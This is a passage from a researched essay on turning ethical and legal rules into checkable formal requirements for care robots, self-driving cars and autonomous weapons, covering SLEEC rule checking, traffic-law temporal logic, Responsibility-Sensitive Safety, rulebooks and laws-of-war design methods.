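Other faults appear only when three or more rules interact. Suppose one rule requires a call within four minutes, and two others, with separate triggers, each ban calls for two minutes. Either ban alone leaves time for the call, but if the second starts just as the first ends, together they can block the full four minutes.

LEGOS-SLEEC, the tool that Feng and colleagues built, therefore examines the whole set. It turns the rules into logical formulas about events and times, and a solver searches for a timeline that makes all the formulas true. Engineers can add different statements to the rules, depending on what they want to know:

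- **Are the rules too weak?** The engineers add a description of something that should never happen. If the solver finds a timeline, the rules allow it.
- **Are the rules too strict?** The engineers add something that the robot must be able to do. If no timeline exists, the rules prevent the robot from doing its job.
- **Is a rule redundant?** The engineers remove the rule and look for a timeline that breaks it while obeying all the others. If there is none, the rule adds nothing.

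One example is a robot that must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and must leave the user within 15 minutes of that call. Each rule sounds harmless, but together they require the robot to leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so it can never stay for the 30 minutes its designers intended. A solver can identify the parts of the rules that cause the problem.

LEGOS-SLEEC also looks for situations in which the robot has broken no rule so far but can no longer avoid breaking one. Suppose the smoke alarm sounds, the robot has not called after 90 seconds, and the user then falls and refuses help. Even the one-minute ban in R3′ now blocks the call until after the deadline. A robot that calls as soon as the alarm sounds would never reach this situation, so whether the rules are at fault depends partly on how promptly the designers expect it to act. The search is not exhaustive, and Feng and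 colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover one class of these conflicts.

The evaluation covered nine systems, including care robots, a forest-protection drone and a driver-attention monitor, with 233 rules in total. Each analysis took less than a minute on a laptop. The results list 20 conflicts that arise only in particular situations, 8 redundant rules, 2 cases of rules that were too strict and 38 cases of rules that were too weak. These add up to 68, but the paper's abstract gives 62, and a later paper on the same tool gives 40 for the same number of rules. Rules that were too weak were the most common fault, even though the teams had already reviewed their rules by hand.

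The conflicts would have been hard to find by reading, because each involved two or three rules and depended on two or three measures out of at least 20. But Feng and colleagues wrote the case studies themselves, although different people wrote the rules and built the tool. They also found no over-strict rules in the ALMI set, whereas Calinescu and colleagues later used the same method to find the fault that makes the robot abandon an unconscious user. The rules may have changed in between, or perhaps nobody in 2024 had listed "help someone who cannot answer" as something the robot must be able to do, and the solver can test only for purposes that have been listed.

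The tool is also meant for people who don't write software. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) report in *LEGOS-SLEEC* that users of an early version struggled with the syntax and received far more information than they needed. The team simplified the explanations and tested them with a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer. All four resolved problems faster with the new version. A test with four people is weak evidence about speed, but it suggests that a doctor or a philosopher can repair a formal rule with some help from software.

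### Values as goals

A finished SLEEC rule does not include the reason for it, so it is hard to tell what would be lost by changing it. Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, propose first writing values as goals, alongside the goals for what the system does and how it adapts. Each of these "normative goals" has standard entries, including the principle, its proxy and the source. Their software then translates the goals, and the tasks that achieve them, into SLEEC rules for LEGOS-SLEEC to check.

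In one example, a patient wears a network of medical sensors that detects emergencies. One normative goal limits monitoring to the vital signs the patient has authorised. Its principle is autonomy, its proxy is consent, and its sources are medical ethics and the regulations on healthcare and data protection. The patient can switch from full to partial monitoring at any time.

The checker found a conflict when a patient made that change while outdoors. One rule told the system to stop outdoor tracking once the new consent settings were in place. Another required it to continue any outdoor tracking already under way. Two requirements engineers met with the engineer responsible for the sensor network, who said that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function. The group agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it, and they removed the requirement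 that had restricted outdoor tracking.

The method exposed the conflict during design and recorded the decision. But the decision is troubling, because a patient who withdraws consent to tracking is asking the system to stop collecting data, and anonymity is a different kind of protection. Silva Junior and colleagues write that resolving such a conflict requires both technical and non-technical stakeholders, but their session included no patient, doctor or lawyer. They present it as a preliminary evaluation of one system, so it shows that the process can work but not that it leads to good compromises.

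### What rules leave out

Townsend and colleagues accept that no set of rules is ever complete, citing Alan Turing's remark that nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. A rule that listed all its exceptions would be too long to use. Townsend and colleagues advise stopping when another round of questions no longer increases anyone's confidence in the rules. This is sensible, but people can be confident in the rules when they have all overlooked the same thing. Calinescu and colleagues list formal criteria for stopping as an open problem. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which sets out how robots can reason with such rules automatically, still calls an ethical review of the entire system essential.

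Stakeholders also disagree, and better logic doesn't settle that. In the trials by Feng and colleagues, people had to discuss at length whether it was bad to let patients disconnect their own health sensors. The solver could show that the rules allowed it, but not whether they should. Townsend and colleagues propose that stakeholders judge which principle matters most in each setting. They accept that more discussion may reveal deeper disagreement and that people may have to live with some moral conflicts, but argue that an open process still makes the result legitimate. That argument depends on how open the process is, and the session on the medical sensors was not very open.

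The proxies may be the hardest problem, because a team can check every rule and still protect the wrong thing. The fall rule treats autonomy as a yes or no at one moment. Calinescu and colleagues point out that consent is a continuing process that people might renew over days or weeks, while a robot reads its sensors many times a second. A resident might have told her family last month that she never wants to be left on the floor, whatever she says at the time. R3′ does not account for this. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* replaces yes-or-no conditions with degrees, which suits words like "distressed", but the rule would still measure assent rather than autonomy itself.

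Calinescu and colleagues partly answer this by being willing to cancel a project. Their grounds for stopping include disagreement among the stakeholders, a rule that needs an ability nobody can build or afford, and a robot that is no longer useful once the team removes its objectionable features. This answers the objection about disagreement well, because stakeholders will usually know that they disagree. It helps less with a missing exception or a poor proxy, because the rules may pass every check and give nobody a reason to stop. It also requires someone who is willing to cancel a project that people have already paid for. When the medical sensors could not respect a patient's withdrawal of consent, the engineers dropped the requirement and kept the project.

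## How far can traffic law be written as formulas?

A team building a care robot has to agree on its rules before formalising them, but designers of driverless cars start with rules that are already in force. Road law is the largest body of existing law that engineers have tried to turn into formulas. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues explain in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that traffic rules are usually imprecise because judges have to decide cases on incomplete evidence. For example, a court may have no measurement of the gap between two cars. A driverless car does measure the gap, but its designers have to decide what gap counts as too small.

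Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich turns traffic rules into formulas in four steps. The researchers first collect the statutes, court decisions and legal commentaries that apply to a situation. They then restate the rule as a precise sentence in ordinary language, so that lawyers can check it. Next, they define each term by quantities a car can measure, such as positions and speeds. Finally, they combine the terms into a formula.

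### One rule in temporal logic

Many traffic rules depend on the order and timing of events. Temporal logic can express these rules by adding operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) uses linear temporal logic, which can express the order of events but not how long they last. The Munich group uses metric temporal logic, which can attach a time interval to each operator.

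German law requires drivers to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front. The Munich version adds an exception for a driver whose gap shrinks because another car cuts in. That driver has a fixed time to restore the distance, which the researchers set at three seconds. With shortened names, the formula is:

```
G( same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0,3](cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in)) ⇒ safe_distance )
```

G means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ⇒ means "implies". O[0,3] means "at least once in the last three seconds", and P means "at the previous moment". The expression "cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in)" is therefore true only at the moment a cut-in begins. In words, if another vehicle is ahead in the same lane and did not begin to cut in during the last three seconds, the gap must be safe.

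If a van begins to cut in at second 10, the condition is false until second 13, so the car complies until then whatever the gap. After that, the gap must be safe. A car that did nothing for two seconds and then braked hard would comply as long as it restored the gap by second 13, though a court might still ask why the driver waited.

The formula also leaves "safe distance" undefined. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017), Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues first wrote the rules with such vague terms in place, then replaced each term with a precise definition and used a theorem prover to check that step. The Munich group defines a safe distance as one that lets the following car stop without a collision if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can.

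### How human drivers score

The researchers ran their motorway formulas on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles on German roads, each lasting several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.9% |
| Do not brake abruptly without reason | 94.9% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left, with exceptions | 99.2% |
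| Do not impede the flow of traffic | 99.8% |
| Do not stop, turn round or reverse; leave a lane for emergency vehicles | 100% |
| All of these rules | 36.6% |

The perfect scores carry little information, because the situations that would test those rules did not arise in the recordings. The failure rates for the other rules add up to about 65%, and about 63% of vehicles broke at least one rule, so very few can have broken more than one. The low total therefore comes mostly from different vehicles each breaking a single rule, rather than from a small group of reckless drivers breaking many.

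More than a third of the vehicles failed to keep the required distance, and strict settings don't explain this result either. The researchers assumed that the following car reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 10 m/s², roughly an emergency stop on a dry road, while the car ahead brakes at 10.5 m/s². If both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the required gap is only about 11 metres. The gap is larger when the following car is faster, reaching 42 metres for a car at 35 m/s behind one at 25 m/s.

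In a later paper, *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff applied the method to junctions. Their stop-sign rule requires a car to stand still for three seconds within a metre of the line. About 90% of the recorded vehicles complied, but most of them never passed a stop sign and so satisfied the formula automatically. The failure rate among drivers who did pass one must have been above about 20%. Most of the offenders rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just beyond it. The rules also leave out pedestrians, cyclists and signals from police officers, which are much of what makes junctions difficult.

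These scores don't show whether the drivers or the formulas are at fault. A driver who stops for two seconds and looks both ways has broken the formula, though many police officers would let it pass. A designer still has to choose between following the formulas and driving as people do, and a car that obeys every formula will behave differently from most of the traffic around it. The Munich group argues that obeying the formulas need not slow traffic down, because automated cars react faster and can safely follow more closely.

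### A safe distance, to the metre

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper by engineers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, starts with a general legal duty rather than a statute. This is the "duty of care", which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. The engineers call their interpretation of it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

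Like aviation engineers, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues could not rely on testing alone, which they estimated would take about 30 billion miles of driving, so they wanted rules that would let them prove a car safe. No rule can keep a car out of every accident, since a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop other cars from driving into it. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), therefore aims for a car that never causes an accident.

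It consists of five common-sense rules, including "Do not hit someone from behind" and "Right-of-way is given, not taken." To formalise the first, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a bad case. The car in front, travelling at speed *w*, suddenly brakes at a rate *B*. The car behind, travelling at speed *v*, takes a time *ρ* to respond and accelerates at a rate *a* throughout that time. It then brakes at a rate *b* until it stops. The smallest safe gap is:

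```
d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)
```

If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. If two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 8 m/s² by the car in front, the result then depends on how hard the car behind will brake.

| Part of the formula | What it measures | If *b* is 4 m/s² | If *b* is 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
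| vρ + ½aρ² | Distance the rear car covers before braking | 15.25 m | 15.25 m |
| (v + aρ)²/(2b) | Distance it covers while braking | 120.1 m | 80.1 m |
| w²/(2B), subtracted | Distance the front car covers while braking | 56.25 m | 56.25 m |
| d | Smallest safe gap | 79 m | 39 m |

The proof that this gap is enough goes step by step through time. The gap between two cars must become unsafe before they can collide. When it does, the rear car has to respond as the formula assumes, and the gap was just long enough for that response to work. The rear car therefore either restores a safe gap or stops without hitting anything, and the argument repeats. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked version of the proof for motion along the lane. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) says the approach is distinctive because it breaks safety down into conditions that an engineer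 can check, without prescribing how the car should drive otherwise.

The formula is exact, but its parameters are judgements about acceptable risk. Raising *b* from 4 to 6 m/s² halves the gap. If the designers assumed the car in front could stop instantly, the gap at *b* = 4 would be 135 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption because it would stop traffic from flowing normally. But if the car in front brakes harder than *B*, the proof no longer applies and the cars may collide.

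The Munich formula is the same one with *a* set to zero, so the difference between 11 and 79 metres comes entirely from the values people put into it. An 11-metre gap leaves almost no margin for a wet road or worn brakes. A 79-metre gap takes more than two and a half seconds to cover, and in heavy traffic other drivers would keep moving into it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the parameters. The 2022 standard IEEE 2846 lists the assumptions about other road users, such as how hard the car in front might brake, that a safety model must include for a set of common driving situations. It does not set values for these assumptions, so two developers can both comply with the standard and still choose very different following distances.

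Even if everyone agrees on the numbers, RSS has no legal basis, as Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff point out, because its rules do not come from any country's law. Mobileye offers an interpretation of the duty of care, but no court has to accept it. The Munich formulas also lack a full legal basis. They start from statutes and judgments, but the researchers chose some settings themselves, including the three seconds at the stop line.

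### When a car has to break a rule

Suppose a cyclist falls in front of a car that is going too fast to stop. The car can stay in its lane and hit the cyclist, or swerve across a double solid line into an empty lane. Either way it breaks a rule, and a list of formulas that must all be true doesn't rank the two violations. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of this research, notes that some temporal logics can also measure how well a car complies. This helps compare two breaches of the same rule, but the designers still have to decide which rule matters more.

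*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method used at the self-driving car company nuTonomy. A rule gives each possible outcome a score, which is zero for full compliance and rises with the severity of the violation. The score for a speed rule might be the number of seconds spent above the limit, and the score for a collision rule might be the energy that the crash transfers to human bodies. A rulebook is a set of such rules in order of priority.

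One outcome is at least as good as another if, wherever it does worse on a rule, it does better on some higher-ranking rule. The case of the cyclist needs only two rules:

| Rule, highest first | Stay in lane | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|
| Do not hit anyone | 1 | 0 |
| Do not cross a double solid line | 0 | 1 |

Crossing the line does worse than staying in the lane on the second rule but better on the first, which ranks higher. No rule above the first favors staying, so the car crosses the line. Censi and colleagues give the same example with an unspecified obstacle instead of a cyclist.

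A rulebook can leave some rules unranked. For example, a car may be able to squeeze past an obstacle without leaving its lane, or cross the lane boundary and leave more room. If nobody has ranked "keep clear of obstacles" against "keep in lane", neither path is better under the rulebook, and the manufacturer may choose. In a planning experiment with a stationary vehicle as the obstacle, the car crossed the boundary when clearance ranked higher and squeezed past when lane-keeping ranked higher. If the obstacle were a cyclist, the ranking would determine how close the car came to a person.

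Strict priorities can also give harsh results, because any improvement on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. Censi and colleagues show this in an experiment on liability. A car travelling at 9.5 m/s suddenly detects two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it, and it can't stop in time. When the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path lets it lose more speed before the impact. If the rulebook instead puts avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault above avoiding those that others cause, the car stays in its lane and crashes at a higher speed, because the vehicle it hits there is on the wrong side of the road and therefore at fault.

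Many people would object to that ranking, but they can at least see it in the rulebook. Censi and colleagues want national or global regulations to set the priorities on safety and liability after public debate, rather than leaving those choices to engineers. Manufacturers would decide the lower-priority rules.

Their own cars used about 15 rules in a limited area. They estimated that covering all the road rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. A set that large may well contain contradictions. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes finding them by running formalised rules side by side, much as software tools do for SLEEC rules.

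### Translating law with language models

Translating 200 rules into formulas by hand for every country would be slow, so researchers have tried to automate the work. *TR2MTL* (2024) used a large language model, with human help, to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) tried to do without human help and measured how often the translations were correct.

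They took twenty rules from German court decisions about the solid white line and asked the model GPT-4.1 to translate them into Prolog, a programming language for logical reasoning. They compared three methods:

| What the model received | Correct rules | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The rule, with instructions to work through four stages | 15 of 20 | 25% |
| The rule in ordinary language, with 19 worked examples | 12 of 20 | 40% |
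| The rule in a simplified, more logical English, with 19 worked examples | 11 of 20 | 45% |

In the best method, the model first identifies who is doing what, and whether the rule requires, forbids or permits it. It then describes the road scene, writes the code and explains the code. The scene description supplies unstated facts that the law depends on, for instance that a solid white line can separate traffic moving in opposite directions.

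One of the rules forbids drivers from using the oncoming lane to overtake on a road with a solid white line. A careless translation would forbid overtaking altogether, including passing a cyclist without crossing the line. The code would run without an error, but the car would stay behind the cyclist. Errors in the names of terms can be just as hard to notice. Zin and colleagues gave the model 60 standard terms but let it invent others, and left checking the new ones to future work. If the model writes "travelling_on" where the rest of the system uses "driving_on", the rule may never apply.

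The test covered only twenty rules about one road marking, and the best two methods differed by only three rules. GPT-4.1 is also well behind the leading models of 2026, so newer ones may do better. Even with a much lower error rate, someone would have to check every rule, because nothing flags the wrong ones. Checking requires knowledge of both the law and the logic, which is the expert labour that automation was meant to save.

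### Careful, competent and reasonable

Some legal terms resist translation by people too. The Munich group had to put numbers on several expressions before a computer could check its motorway rules:

| Expression in the rule | What the computer checks |
|---|---|
| Braking "abruptly" on an open road | Slowing at more than 2 m/s² |
| "Congestion" | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less |
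| "Slightly higher speed" | Less than 20 km/h faster |
| "Impedes the traffic flow" | At least 54 km/h below the speed that the limits and conditions allow |

Each number is defensible, but a judge could reasonably choose another, or vary it for conditions such as fog. Lawmakers leave words such as "careful" and "reasonable" open partly for this reason. Like the care robot's rules, a list of careless manoeuvres could never be complete, so courts decide afterwards whether a driver was careless, and their decisions gradually show other drivers what careful driving requires. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the meaning of care depends on social norms that change over time. A formula fixes that meaning at the time of writing. Engineers can test it before the car goes on sale, but it cannot adapt to an unforeseen case as a court can.

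Britain's law relies on a broad standard. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if it was designed or adapted to travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. In judging whether it can travel safely, the Secretary of State for Transport must have particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles. The Act requires the government to frame that statement so that automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and will make roads safer.

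The Department for Transport published ten draft principles for automated vehicles in June 2026. Its consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), acknowledges that an earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving. Respondents instead described behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, and the draft does the same. Some of its principles are close to rules that a computer could check, such as complying with speed limits and road markings. Others remain open-ended, such as taking "safe, timely and contextually appropriate action" when a hazard appears.

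Respondents also suggested a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department decided against one because small early deployments would not produce enough data to show whether a vehicle met it. It prefers to assess behaviour, and two British agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use for people. In the Netherlands, the vehicle authority is considering a test that defines a careful and competent driver as someone skilled enough to enter training as a driving examiner. These methods rely on a trained person's judgement where the Munich group would use a formula. They can account for circumstances that no formula covers, but two examiners may disagree about the same drive.

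The draft also restricts the human driving data that developers may use as a benchmark, which should sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and following the traffic rules. The last condition could exclude a lot of ordinary driving. Almost two thirds of the vehicles in the German motorway recordings would fail it under the Munich formulas, though a British examiner would probably be more lenient.

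The ten principles are proposals. The consultation on them was due to close on 9 September 2026, according to *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a summary by the law firm CMS. The summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full regulatory framework. A United Nations regulation with a similar standard, "competent and careful", could come into force in early 2027 if countries adopt it. It would also require manufacturers to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough.

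## How do the laws of war limit the design of a weapon?

International humanitarian law governs armed conflict. Most of its rules on attacks specify what people must find out, what they must weigh and when they must stop, and few of its rules are as easy to measure as a speed limit. Engineers who design a weapon that chooses its own targets have to decide which parts of these duties the weapon can perform and which must stay with a person.

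Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the three duties that bear most directly on design. Suppose a small armed aircraft circles over a valley, looking for mobile missile launchers:

| Duty | What attackers must do | What the designers have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only combatants and military objectives, and in case of doubt treat a person as a civilian | Whether the sensors can tell a launcher from a lorry carrying pipes |
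| Proportionality | Refrain if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage | Who estimates the harm, who values the advantage, and how old either estimate may be |
| Precautions in attack | Do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if the facts change | Whether the aircraft can detect a change, and whether anyone can still stop it |

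These duties apply to attacks, so using the same aircraft may be lawful over an empty desert and unlawful over a town. A person's status can also change without their appearance changing. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection once they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight.

### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers reviewing a bomb ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering, whether anyone can aim it accurately enough, and whether a treaty bans it. The answers for the launcher-hunting aircraft also depend on where it flies and what its software does there. The lawyers therefore need test results from the engineers,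 and they may need to repeat the review when the software changes.

The review gives weaker assurance than the certification of an airliner, because the same defence ministry may order a weapon, pay for it and review it. The Protocol doesn't require an independent reviewer or a published result. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, though it reviews new weapons under its own policy.

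Companies now develop much of the relevant AI before any defence ministry orders it, and nothing obliges them to design it around the law of armed conflict. If the legal review comes only at the end of development, the ministry may have to choose between an expensive redesign and a weapon it cannot lawfully use.

Tony Gillespie proposes deriving requirements from the law at the start. His *New Technologies and Design for the Laws of Armed Conflict* (2015) claims that a properly planned procurement process can produce military systems that comply fully with the law. *Good Practice for the Development of Autonomous Weapons*, a later article in the same journal, extends the point to every stage of procurement and use.

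### From legal duties to authorised powers

*Drone Laws* (2011), a critical summary by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, describes an early version of the method. Gillespie and Robin West, then colleagues at the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, started with the chain of command for an unmanned aircraft, in which people already hold authority for particular actions. They asked which of those people a machine could replace without breaking the law's requirements, which they grouped under necessity, humanity, distinction and proportionality. They thought that people are good at qualitative decisions and machines at quantitative ones, so engineers had to turn qualitative criteria into quantitative ones. They also accepted that a fully autonomous armed aircraft might never be acceptable.

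Gillespie later used a layered control architecture called 4D/RCS, whose designers intended it for military command, from headquarters down to the motors of a vehicle. Each decision belongs to a "node", which can be a person, a machine or a mixture of the two. Every node takes orders from exactly one node in the layer above. Gillespie's *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022) sets out what happens inside a node:

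1. The node receives a task, with criteria for success, and checks that the task is within its authority.
2. It draws up possible plans and uses a model of its surroundings to predict what each would lead to.
3. It ranks the plans against the criteria.
4. It checks whether it has the authority to carry out the best plan and, if not, tries the next one.
5. If it has no authority for any of them, it goes into a fail-safe mode and informs the node above.

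A node's authority, or "authorised power", is the range of actions it may take without referring to the node above. Everything else is forbidden by default, including actions nobody thought of, so designers don't have to foresee every bad action.

For the aircraft over the valley, the method might produce a division like this one, with invented figures:

| Node | What it decides | What it may do without asking | What it must refer upwards |
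|---|---|---|---|
| Commander (a person) | Whether destroying launchers justifies the risk to civilians | Approve attacks in this valley for two hours | Attacks anywhere else |
| Operator (a person) | Whether this vehicle is a lawful target now | Approve one attack at a time | Any target within 500 metres of a building |
| Mission computer | Which vehicles to inspect, and in what order | Search, follow and report | Any release of a weapon |
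| Flight controls | How to fly the chosen path | Steer inside the valley | Any path that leaves the valley |

Engineers can turn each entry into a requirement and test it. For example, the aircraft must not release a weapon unless the operator approved an attack on that same vehicle within the last 30 seconds. The duty to call off an attack adds requirements for the radio link, because an operator who loses contact can't cancel it. The engineers might specify that if the link fails, the approval lapses and the aircraft turns away.

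The law also affects the choice of sensors. If the aircraft approaches at 100 metres per second and can identify a vehicle from 2 kilometres away, the operator has at most 20 seconds to decide. If trials show that operators need 30 seconds to examine the picture properly, the team has to fit a sensor that can identify the vehicle from 3 kilometres, slow the aircraft down, or make it circle until the operator has decided. Gillespie insists that people in the chain get enough time and information for a considered decision. He expects measuring how long they need to be difficult, because it requires a model of the decision-maker.

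### Where the weapon example stops

The worked example in Gillespie's 2019 book starts from an existing military system and replaces human nodes with automated ones step by step, while keeping enough time for a person to assess each action. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* considers software that identifies targets for a pilot about to release a weapon. The two main problems it identifies are keeping a reliable link to the weapon and reliably identifying targets, non-targets and civilian objects.

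Authorised powers help a good deal with the link, because the designers can forbid any attack that lacks a current approval, but they help much less with identification. Suppose the software mistakes a lorry carrying pipes for a launcher. The lorry is in the right valley at the right time, and the operator sees a blurred shape labelled "launcher" and approves the attack. Every check on authority passes. The limits reduce the damage a false identification can do, but they can't correct it.

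The order of steps inside the node can also leave the operator unaware of a safer plan. Suppose the plan with the least risk to civilians is to wait for the lorry to move away from a house, but waiting would exceed the two hours. The node has no authority for that plan, so it moves to the next one, which may be to request an attack at once. The five steps don't require it to tell the operator that it has rejected a safer plan. The team could fix this by requiring the node to report any rejected plan that ranked higher, or by setting a minimum standard for the plans it may choose. Gillespie makes a related proposal to build in triggers that make the system consult a person before certain critical actions.

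These gaps make "comply fully" too strong a claim for the method. It can show who holds the authority for each action and where that authority ends. Separate evidence is needed to show whether the people at the top set lawful limits and whether the sensors give them accurate information.

### Who answers for a self-driving car?

Gillespie and Steve Hailes, a colleague at University College London, apply the same method to cars. Gillespie's explanation, reprinted in Self Driving Cars 360's *How to engineer self-driving cars with risk and responsibility in mind*, separates making a decision from having the authority to act on it. Cruise control decides when to speed up and has the authority to do so until the driver takes it back. A satnav decides on a route, but only the driver has the authority to follow it.

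In his main example, an automated car is following another car, which pulls out to pass a parked one while a line of traffic approaches from the other direction. The automated car can stop and wait, or follow, which may mean exceeding the speed limit. Under the method, the designers would decide beforehand which node may order the car across the centre of the road and whether any node may order it to exceed the limit. A node without the authority must look for more information, refer the decision to a node with that authority, or enter a fail-safe mode, which here might mean waiting behind the parked car.

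Gillespie's top-level requirement is that an enquiry must be able to trace every decision to an identifiable person or role-holder in the organisation that uses or supplies the system. Its purpose is to let an investigator find out, after a crash, which node made the decision and who had given it the power to act. This information would be especially useful in disputes between a manufacturer and its suppliers.

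A company's diagram would not settle who is legally liable, because it can't bind a court. The English and Scottish Law Commissions preferred a much simpler division, in which a vehicle either drives itself or doesn't, and levels of autonomy in between have no legal meaning. They concluded that the organisations behind a self-driving vehicle should be responsible for how it drives. The nodes in the diagram could show whether a design counts as self-driving, but Parliament and the courts decide the definition.

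Gillespie also sketches a care robot with the elderly resident as the top node. The robot may offer her medicine but may not force her to take it, which would be assault. If a fall leaves her unconscious, the robot has nobody at the top to consult. The designers would have to authorize the robot, or someone outside the home, in advance to act in her place.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor puts the check in one place instead of at every node. It is an early run-time monitor, placed between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described it in 2009 and named it after the device that limits a steam engine's speed.

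The governor contains two kinds of coded rule. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and might forbid an attack close to a religious site. Obligations come from the mission orders, and might call for an attack on a certain type of vehicle in a certain area. The governor applies this test:

```
permit = (no prohibition is violated) ∧ (at least one obligation applies)
```

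If an attack passes, the governor searches the available weapons, aiming patterns and release positions for the combination that would do the least harm to civilians. It blocks the attack if even that combination would do too much harm for a target of that military importance.

Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in simulation. One scenario recreated an incident in Afghanistan in which a US drone's camera showed Taliban fighters gathered at a funeral. In the simulation, the fighters were a valid target, but the aircraft held its fire because it was prohibited from attacking them in a cemetery.

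The demonstration tested only the governor's logic, because the simulation supplied the facts that would be hardest to obtain in a war. The governor's inputs identified the people as fighters and the place as a cemetery, and humans had decided beforehand how much each type of target mattered.

Arkin argued that robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, since a robot has no fear or anger and can wait when it is unsure. Proponents still make similar claims, and *Programmed to Obey* (2025) describes their hope for less civilian harm and human suffering. The argument is plausible for mistakes that soldiers make in a panic, but it assumes that the robot can recognise whom it may lawfully attack.

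### Can a sensor recognise a combatant?

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, has argued that robots can't distinguish civilians from combatants as the laws of war require. He said they lacked three things: sensors good enough to tell the two apart, a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could use, and the situational awareness that lets a person see what others are doing and why. Image recognition has improved greatly since he first made this argument in the 2000s, so his objection about sensors is weaker than it was. The missing definition is a harder problem, because whether someone is taking part in hostilities can depend on their intentions and on what they did a minute ago.

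Objects are easier to recognise. A warship is military by its nature, and it doesn't look or sound much like a ferry. But recognising an object may not be enough to make attacking it lawful. The Israeli Harpy, a weapon that circles until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database and attacks if the radar isn't friendly. It doesn't check whether the radar is at an air-defence site or on the roof of a hospital.

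Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that people can choose where to use them. *Out of the loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) argues that the law doesn't ban such weapons as a class, and that even one with crude recognition could be lawful in a place with no civilians. Many existing uses come close to this. Shephard Media's *Legal experts and diplomats urge tighter rules to rein in 'killer robots'* reports that militaries tend to use autonomous weapons against defined military targets, for limited periods and away from cities.

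Some arithmetic shows how much the choice of place can matter. Suppose a recognition system correctly flags 99% of launchers and wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles:

| Place | Launchers present | Other vehicles present | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of flagged vehicles that are not launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy valley road | 100 | 9,900 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| Closed military area | 900 | 100 | 891 | 1 | About 0.1% |

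The software is the same in both places, but half of the vehicles it flags on the busy road are not launchers. The defenders are therefore right that a limit on place can turn an unacceptable weapon into one that rarely picks the wrong target. Engineers can also test whether the aircraft stays inside the boundary and stops when its time runs out.

But those tests don't show that the area is closed to civilians. That claim rests on intelligence, which gets less reliable with time because families who fled in the morning may come back in the afternoon. The 1% error rate is also doubtful because an enemy, unlike the weather an airliner has to cope with, has a reason to fool the sensors. If the enemy disguises launchers as lorries, for instance, real lorries may look more like launchers to the software than they did in any trial.

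The International Committee of the Red Cross accepts part of the defenders' argument and supports limits similar to those many defenders would use. In 2021, it called for new binding rules that would let autonomous weapons target only objects that are military by nature, and would limit where, for how long and on what scale the weapons may be used. It also wanted to ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users can't sufficiently predict, and those that target people. It doesn't think limits on place or time make it acceptable for a sensor to select a person as a target.

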